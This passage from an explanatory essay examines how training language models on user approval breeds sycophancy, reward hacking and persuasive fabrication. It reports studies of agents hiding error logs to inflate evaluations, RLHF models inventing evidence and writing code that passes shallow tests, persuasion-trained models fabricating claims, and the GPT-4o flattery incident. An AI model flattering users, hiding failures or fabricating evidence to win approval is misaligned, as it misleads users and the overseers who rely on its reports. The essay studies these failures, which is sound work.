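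A corrected ranking may be no more accurate than the uncorrected one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, to compare both kinds of ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Correcting for formatting changed this to 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. Correcting for length and language as well moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places and lowered the correlation to 0.64.

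The corrections therefore showed no sign of bringing the ranking closer to capability, possibly because better models also write fuller and clearer answers, so correcting for style also removes some of the effect of quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

Companies can also influence their ratings by choosing what to submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish a score only for the version they released. They counted 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated version will appear about 20 points better than it is.

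Arena replied that the real advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It said that any developer could test several versions, and promised to label some scores "provisional" until 2,000 votes had come in after release. The software developer Simon Willison had already argued that an earlier reply from Arena ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the winner. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that several of the critics have a stake in the dispute because they work at Cohere, which also submits models to the leaderboard.

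Arena's argument is convincing about luck, because a version that was merely lucky will lose its lead as people keep voting. But more votes won't remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. If one of the 27 versions is wordier and warmer, and voters like that, it will keep its lead even if it is no more accurate than the rest.

### When uptake tracks correctness

Acceptance is more informative when people could have found the answer without help. In Bansal and colleagues' study, the book reviews were an exception to the main finding. Explaining the AI's top choice on these reviews improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that most people judged correctly by themselves. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious errors and learned to rely on the AI less.

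Checking also has to be quick and easy. Kim and colleagues' participants could check many of Theta's answers by clicking a link, but 189 of the 308 never did. Those who clicked spent about twice as long on the question. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% if they didn't, though people who click may already be more careful.

Rewarding people for accuracy may not stop wrong AI advice from misleading them. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 812 people in which access to wrong AI advice reduced the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. Rewarding accuracy didn't significantly reduce that drop.

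People also need to learn about errors soon enough to change how much they trust the system. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and reasoning questions with an AI assistant whose advice in the early conversations was either always accurate or never accurate. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went on to trust the accurate assistants 67% of the time and the inaccurate ones 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistants persuaded people 48% of the time and the accurate ones 38%, which was not a reliable difference. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

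Uptake measures correctness well when users can quickly see mistakes, as when a programmer runs a short script and it crashes at once. Someone who asks for tax advice but can't judge it without an accountant may learn of a mistake only from an audit years later, so their thumbs-up mostly reflects how convincing the advice sounded.

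## Why can more training on uptake make answers less honest?

Developers who use uptake only to compare models may pick the wrong one if the signal is biased. Training on uptake also makes the answers people welcome more common, including false ones. Shapira and colleagues worked out when such training makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. This can happen even if the reward model predicts people's reactions perfectly.

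### How training changes the mix of answers

Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. It doesn't. The model could agree or correct the user, in many different wordings, and before training on uptake it gives each possible answer a base probability. The developer then trains the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

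average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the base probabilities, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A small β makes movement expensive, so the model stays close to where it started, while a large β lets the reward dominate. Real training only approximates the best solution, but the solution itself is simple:

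new probability of answer y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

r(y) is the reward for answer y, and exp is the exponential function. Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the base model's answers, and dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In an invented example, the base model agrees with the user 30% of the time. Users accept agreement with probability 0.8 and a correction with probability 0.5, and the developer uses these probabilities as the reward. Because the rewards differ by 0.3, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.3β). At β = 4 that is a factor of 3.3, which raises the odds from 3 to 7 to about 10 to 7.

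| β | Model agrees with the false belief | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.59 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.68 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.77 |

As the model agrees with more false beliefs, people accept more of its answers, although it may not have forgotten anything about muscle. If it still answers correctly when nobody hints at a belief, the training has made it less honest.

Showing users the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect. With four answers, the user sees a correction only when all four are corrections, which happens 24% of the time. The user sees agreement the other 76% of the time, and with ten answers that rises to 97%.

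### When does false agreement grow?

Real answers vary in reward even when they take the same side. To allow for this, Shapira and colleagues let g(y) be 1 if answer y endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They proved that

change in agreement = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers, meaning the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of exp(βr) than corrections do. Since g is always 0 or 1, an equivalent formula is

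change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base model's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average of exp(βr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average among corrections. In the muscle example at β = 4, m₁ is 24.5, m₀ is 7.4 and Z is 12.5. That gives a rise of 29 percentage points, from 30% to 59%.

When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly β × Cov(g, r). Agreement then grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections. A developer can check this before training by scoring a sample of both kinds of answer.

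For best-of-N selection, where N is the number of answers drawn, the result is

change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U(y) is the share of the base model's answers whose reward is no higher than y's. An answer with U = 0.9 has a higher reward than three other answers drawn from the base model 73% of the time, while one with U = 0.5 does so only 12.5% of the time. A larger N therefore favours whatever traits are common among the answers with the very highest rewards. The proof assumes no ties for the top reward.

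Under these formulas, the argument fails if users reward corrections, because training then pushes the model towards the truth. If the two acceptance rates in the example are swapped, agreement falls from 30% to 11% at β = 4.

The drift is also small when the base model is sure of the truth, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. Shapira and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the drift, but enough pressure can still produce it. If the base model agrees only 1% of the time, the original acceptance rates raise this to 3% at β = 4 and 17% at β = 10.

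More training can increase agreement even when corrections earn a higher average reward. Suppose users accept corrections with probability 0.6 and most agreeing answers with probability 0.5, but one agreeing answer in fifty is so well put that everybody accepts it. At β = 4, agreement falls from 30% to 24%. At β = 10, it rises to 38%, because the answers everybody accepts have grown from 0.6% of the model's output to 29%. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which reward and quality are correlated in the base model's output but strong optimisation still favours a rare bad answer. A few rare but exceptionally popular corrections could also reverse a drift towards agreement.

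### How much checking would stop it?

Users can stop the drift if enough of them check answers and reject false agreement. If a share q of users do this, the acceptance rate for false agreement falls to 0.8 × (1 − q). At q = 37.5%, it equals the 0.5 acceptance rate for corrections, and the drift stops. Less checking only slows the drift. At q = 20%, agreement still reaches 63% at β = 10.

But users have to check the answers they like, and they may be more inclined to check answers that surprise them. Checking corrections also helps if users accept the ones they confirm, but in the example 60% of users would have to check them before corrections became as popular as agreement.

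*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) shows that checking surprising answers more often than others can encourage sycophancy even when nobody rewards agreement. In its theory, a user doesn't know how reliable a model is in her own field, and the company wants it to look as reliable there as it advertises. A more reliable model leans less on what the user already thinks, so its answers tend to be further from her view. If she checks every answer equally often, the company does best by exaggerating the model's answers, which makes it look more reliable than it is. If she checks surprising answers sufficiently more often, the company does best by moving some answers closer to her view, because she checks those less.

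In Cheng and Reshidi's theory, truthful reporting is never the company's best policy, whatever the pattern of checking. This result assumes that the company deliberately optimises its reputation and that the user knows its reporting policy. Cheng and Reshidi don't test the theory on real users.

### How raters' bias gets into the reward model

The muscle example used users' true acceptance rates as the reward. In RLHF, developers usually estimate rewards from comparisons, often with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

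log-odds that a rater prefers y to y′ = r(y) − r(y′)

If raters prefer false agreement to a correction 60% of the time, the log-odds are log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so the fitted reward is 0.41 higher for agreement. With unlimited data and preferences that fit this formula, the gap in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds over all comparisons between the two. If the preferences don't fit the formula, a large enough bias toward agreement still creates a gap.

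Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections, because the average is taken over log-odds. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower. That lower average does little to stop training from increasing agreement, because training soon drops the terrible answers and keeps the popular ones. A model that agreed 30% of the time would already agree 37% of the time at β = 1.

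Raters with this bias favour whichever side of a debate the user took, so collecting prompts from both sides won't remove it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may arise because raters find agreement more supportive or because they share the user's misconception.

If shared misconceptions contribute to the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such feedback produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters, but they didn't test this. If they are right, training on uptake would be especially likely to make models sycophantic, because thumbs-ups, hearts and accepted edits usually come from the person who made the request.

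### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models for a bias toward agreeing with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. The reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored them. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and those written to put accuracy first scored higher on the rest.

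These gaps predicted how false agreement changed under optimisation. The researchers drew N answers from a separate model and kept the one with the highest reward score. As N grew, false agreement became more common where the reward favoured agreement and less common elsewhere. The same model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

The instructions may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for encouraging language. The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the drift, but they do not test it.

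The reward models that Shapira and colleagues used are small and dated. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes newer ones, and measures how often a reward model that had preferred the right answer switches to a wrong one that the user suggests. The rate ranged from 12% to 87% across five models and four sets of questions. Within one family of models, the version with 8 billion parameters switched less often than the one with 0.6 billion (25% of maths questions against 60%). Shapira and colleagues found little difference between their three reward models, but those differed in design as well as size.

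A reward model that favours agreement on some prompts won't necessarily make the trained model more sycophantic overall. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three open models through training and tested them for sycophancy in three ways after each stage. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present after an earlier stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers. The largest increase after that stage came when developers rewarded answers that software could verify, and one of the models, OLMo 3, echoed users' opinions about 12 points more often.

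These results fit the theory that optimisation can strengthen or weaken agreement depending on the reward. They undercut the common assumption that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. But Yang and colleagues studied models trained on published datasets, and reactions from live users might have been more biased.

### Can more feedback fix the reward?

Strong optimisation can also exploit a reward model's mistakes, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this using a "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled comparisons, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels. As the researchers optimised for the proxy's score, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then stalled or fell. At a given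 divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. Fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), but each round of retraining brings a smaller gain.

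More data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained smaller proxies on them. The highest gold score they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of that number, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would roughly double it.

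In the muscle example, even unlimited data wouldn't help, because the reward already matches what users accept. More comparisons would only measure users' bias more precisely. A live test of acceptance wouldn't expose the problem either, since acceptance keeps rising.

### When people can't see everything

People with no taste for agreement can still reward dishonesty if they see only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an evaluator who knows what good work is worth but has to guess at whatever the record leaves out. Training then rewards work for how good it looks. If the best-looking behaviour differs from the best behaviour, Lang and colleagues prove that the trained agent must show at least one of two failures:

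- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent makes the evaluator overestimate its work more than the best policy would, and its work looks better as a result.
- **Overjustification:** the agent makes the evaluator underestimate its work less than the best policy would, but does worse work in the process.

In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, another piece of software. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can hide a failure by suppressing error messages, but this subtracts 1 more point. The evaluator sees only a log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either stopped there or hid a failure. "Suspicion" in the table is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure in that case.

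| Chance of success | Suspicion | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Tries, shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Tries, hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 10% | 90% | Tries, shows errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Tries, hides errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| 10% | 90% | Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −4.4 |

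When the agent has an even chance of success and the evaluator is 50% suspicious that errors are being hidden, training selects the agent that hides its errors. A hidden failure is worth −5 in total, but the evaluator values the log at −2 because the evaluator thinks the agent may have stopped early. This overvaluation is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors scores better than showing them until suspicion exceeds five-sixths.

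Greater suspicion causes a different problem when the installation will probably fail. The agent should then stop after the drivers, but a short log looks like a cover-up. Training instead selects an agent that attempts the installation and displays the errors. This behavior is called overjustification, and it scores 3.5 points lower than stopping.

Lang and colleagues confirmed these predictions with small simulated agents. They also tried giving the learning algorithm the beliefs the evaluator would form on seeing each log. That produced the best policy in three of four test cases, but the agent with an even chance of success still hid its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's feedback was the same in both cases. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the same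 approach, which treats feedback as a judgment of what a person believed the AI did.

These are toy problems, and real evaluators don't have such exact beliefs. An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly wouldn't be misled on average, because they would discount short logs by the right amount. But users can hardly know a model that well when its developer can release a new version every five hours, as Cursor could with Composer.

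## Does rewarding uptake make models more persuasive than right?

In theory, training on people's reactions can make a model's wrong answers more convincing. In practice, this depends on what models learn and whether people believe the wrong answers. In the best-known experiment, Wen and colleagues had people judge work from models before and after RLHF. People accepted far more wrong answers after RLHF, but a later review of the code found problems that change what the result means.

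### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues compared the correctness of a model's answers (the "oracle reward") with the approval of evaluators who had limited time (the "human reward"). They trained the model on a third reward, an automatic substitute for the evaluators. If RLHF raises approval but not correctness, the model has become more persuasive without becoming more right.

One model read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. Another wrote Python programs, which counted as correct if they passed all of the problem's tests (34 on average). Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters.

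For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, a pilot study showed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This crude reward agreed with evaluators' verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as evaluators agreed with one another (0.63).

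Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which outputs came from the trained model.

| Training reward | Change in approval | False acceptance rate | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
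| Questions: Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness hardly rose in any of the three runs. With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of answers after training, which is worse than chance. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because the people judging answers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests.

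The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the model produced plausible statistics and picked out quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer. It also argued more consistently, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake.

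The programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators found this hard to read, so they relied on running tests, which the code tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test the evaluator tried.

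None of this shows that the models recognized their answers as wrong. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model, perhaps because there was no hidden intention to find.

As a control, the researchers repeated the training with correctness as the reward and had people judge outputs on 160 of the 250 test questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false acceptance rate increased much less than under the original reward. On the reading questions, the training didn't reward better arguments, and the model's weak explanations often left evaluators unsure. On the programs, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether the code worked. Whether reinforcement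 learning makes errors convincing therefore depends largely on the reward.

### What the code review found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found that the question-answering model usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o, asked to compare the short and full versions, judged that about 88% of the short ones left out necessary information. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

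They then reran the question-answering experiment that used Arena votes. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run it had stayed around 50%.

In a reply printed with the review, the original researchers said they had built the flaws into the reward on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that they had never told the models to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception, and that popular training software often truncates text. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper doesn't mention the truncation or the missing passages, and presents its method as standard RLHF.

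The reply is convincing about the reward model. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract they haven't read is in much the same position as the reward model, and may well reward a fluent answer. The reply is less convincing about the truncated passages. A model that can't see the evidence can't learn to be right, so arguing better is almost the only way it can earn more reward. The question-answering results therefore show what a model learns when it can do little except persuade, and are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

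But the rerun doesn't show that ordinary RLHF is safe either, because it involved no human evaluators. About 28% of the model's answers were still wrong, and nobody knows whether people would have found those answers more convincing than before. The rerun also changed several things at once. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-information problems back but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that missing information fully explains the original reward hacking.

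The programming result holds up better. The software truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the model could still see most problems in full, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The bigger weakness is that the result comes from ten students and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

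Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger. They say that training on users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people, and Carroll co-wrote the work with Williams on the manipulation of users. But they question how often training on paid annotators' judgements has the same effect.

### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for an audience. They had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

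For each source, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the message that most of them preferred. In a second version of the training, it also learned to predict the comments that the simulated people made about both messages. Another language model then checked new messages for problems. These are the results for the second version:

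| What the checker looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements with numbers not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Campaign statements with populist language | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Posts with numbers not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
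| Posts encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, about three more posts in every hundred. For Llama, the same measure fell by more than a quarter. Rates rose in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, but most increases were small in absolute terms.

The measure of "disinformation" is also narrow. The checker looked only for numbers in a message that weren't in the source. It caught a real error in a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. But it would also flag a correct figure that the model added, and miss a false claim with no number in it.

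Some of the results depended on how the simulated audience was described. El and Zou first gave each simulated person a short biography, then repeated the experiment with people described only by traits such as age, education and income. Misleading sales pitches and populist language still increased in the repeat, but on average, invented numbers in campaign statements did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

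Real people also preferred the trained model's writing. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of sales pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. The statistical test treats these choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

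Deception can explain very little of that preference. Misleading pitches rose by only about a third of a percentage point. Even if every additional misleading pitch had won its comparison, that would account for less than 0.2 of the six points the trained model gained in its share of choices. The rest must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for the checker to detect. Qwen's results also suggest that deception did little to win buyers. Training made misleading claims more common in its sales pitches but barely made the pitches more popular with simulated buyers, who chose them 50.5% of the time.

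The experiment therefore gives some evidence that training on an audience's choices produces more misleading text, but not that the misleading text persuades the audience. One pitch written after training described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A buyer choosing between two pitches can't check that claim, though feedback collected after delivery might reveal if it was false.

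### Training models to change political opinions

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved almost 77,000 British adults. Most of them discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which had instructions to argue for a particular position. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing people's opinions afterwards with those of a control group. They also had a language model rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

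Researchers tested two ways of making models more persuasive. The first used about 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For two open Llama models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

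The second method trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. It made their claims 4.9 points more accurate but had no detectable effect on persuasion. By contrast, choosing each reply for the highest predicted persuasive effect made the models' claims less accurate.

The gap was larger between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the training to show whether user feedback was responsible.

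Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than telling them to use stories or appeal to moral values. Under that instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

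The false claims themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims didn't detectably increase persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People seem to have responded to the amount of apparent evidence, whether or not it was true.

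The conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conversations. People in those conversations therefore heard roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, with no easy way to tell them apart. People in a typical conversation heard about 5 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one.

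### Can persuasion and truth rise together?

Persuasion and accuracy can improve together. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model raised persuasion by about 1.8 points. A more capable model can draw on more facts and argue better with them.

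The earlier formula, uptake = c × h + (1 − c) × f, helps explain how training will raise uptake. Here c is the share of answers that are right, and h and f are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Raising accuracy (c) by one point adds (h − f) points to uptake, while raising false acceptance (f) by one point adds (1 − c) points. Suppose a model is right half the time and people accept 80% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. An extra point of accuracy then adds 0.35 points of uptake, and an extra point of false acceptance adds 0.5.

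As a model's wrong answers become more convincing, it gains less from becoming more accurate, and the reverse is also true. If false acceptance climbs to 70%, an extra point of accuracy adds only 0.1, because people accept wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. If accuracy climbs to 72%, an extra point of false acceptance adds only 0.28. Which route training takes will depend on how hard each kind of improvement is as well as how much reward it brings. In the original question-answering experiment, the truncated passages made accuracy almost impossible to improve. With full passages, the model could get more reward by reading them.

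This reasoning assumes that the model can choose its answer. A model that has to sell a product or support a candidate can't switch sides when the evidence is against it. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) studied this situation using records of historical London trials. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor and tried to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, to convict. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction over three rounds.

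After training against a juror who started at 10%, an 8-billion-parameter prosecutor raised that figure by an average of 86 points, up from 37 before training. Its fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Training against a juror who started undecided led to less fabrication, perhaps because ordinary arguments were enough more often. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, which they hadn't been trained to do.

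Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 arguments, adjusting for the difficulty of the case and the prompt. Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most strongly associated with a larger change in the juror's belief, but so were some legitimate tactics, including logical argument. The reward didn't distinguish honest tactics from dishonest ones, so training could reinforce whichever effective tactics the model found most easily. The juror was a language model, and people might have been harder to fool.

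Some of the fabrication may not have been strictly dishonest. When the researchers asked the prosecutor models whether their invented claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising the inventions as false. Training may have made the models worse at judging the evidence as well as less likely to stick to it. Teaching them to detect fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest, and the best results came from combining guidance, honest examples and penalties for misconduct.

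A model that must argue a fixed side needs falsehoods more when few facts support that side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false, but the model was about as good at promoting them as at debunking them. Belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for a theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against.

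In another experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. Promoting a conspiracy theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by 11.0. There are usually true facts to cite on both sides of a policy debate, but far fewer in support of a false conspiracy theory, so this result is compatible with the finding that false claims didn't make political arguments more persuasive.

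Prior knowledge can also protect people from being persuaded of a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues pooled four experiments and found that AI assistants were somewhat more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. Almost all of this advantage came from people who were already right and confident about it, because they were hard to talk out of their view. People with little confidence were about as easy to move towards a wrong answer as towards a right one. People are most likely to ask for help when they aren't sure of the answer, so this protection may be of little use when models are trained on their reactions.

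People may even rate the misleading answer higher. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, people rated arguments for their chosen conspiracy theory 4.11 out of 5 and arguments against it 3.84. They also found the model more collaborative when it promoted the theory, and trusted AI more afterwards. The researchers suggest this may be because people had picked theories they already half believed, so debunking a theory meant challenging their judgement.

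## Does it make models flatter and manipulate their users?

People like being agreed with, so a model trained on their reactions can learn to flatter them, even about matters that have no right answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of this in a live product. A simulated experiment published a few months earlier suggests the same kind of training can teach a model to manipulate the users who are easiest to influence.

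### The GPT-4o update

For each update to ChatGPT, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't say what that signal was.

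Changes that look harmless on their own can together make a model flatter its users. In an invented example, suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.20 points higher than a flattering one, while a reward based on users' clicks scores the flattering one 0.30 higher. If the click reward makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer still scores 0.05 higher overall (0.14 − 0.09). Now suppose that memory helps the model tailor its flattery, so that the flattering answer's lead on clicks grows to 0.50. This would make no difference without the click reward, but with it the flattering answer scores 0.01 higher overall (0.15 − 0.14), and training starts to reinforce flattery. OpenAI reports that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

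The combined model did well on OpenAI's offline tests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test results. It relied on the results and released the model, and later said this was the wrong call.

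The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, it attributed the problem to several changes.

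Later reporting puts more of the blame on users' approval. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four of them said the version OpenAI released, known internally as HH, had stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. By then the return rate had become an important measure at the company. When OpenAI's teams looked for the cause, they found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

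The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

Uptake therefore contributed to the failure twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to release the resulting model. Removing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the reward would have fixed only the first problem.

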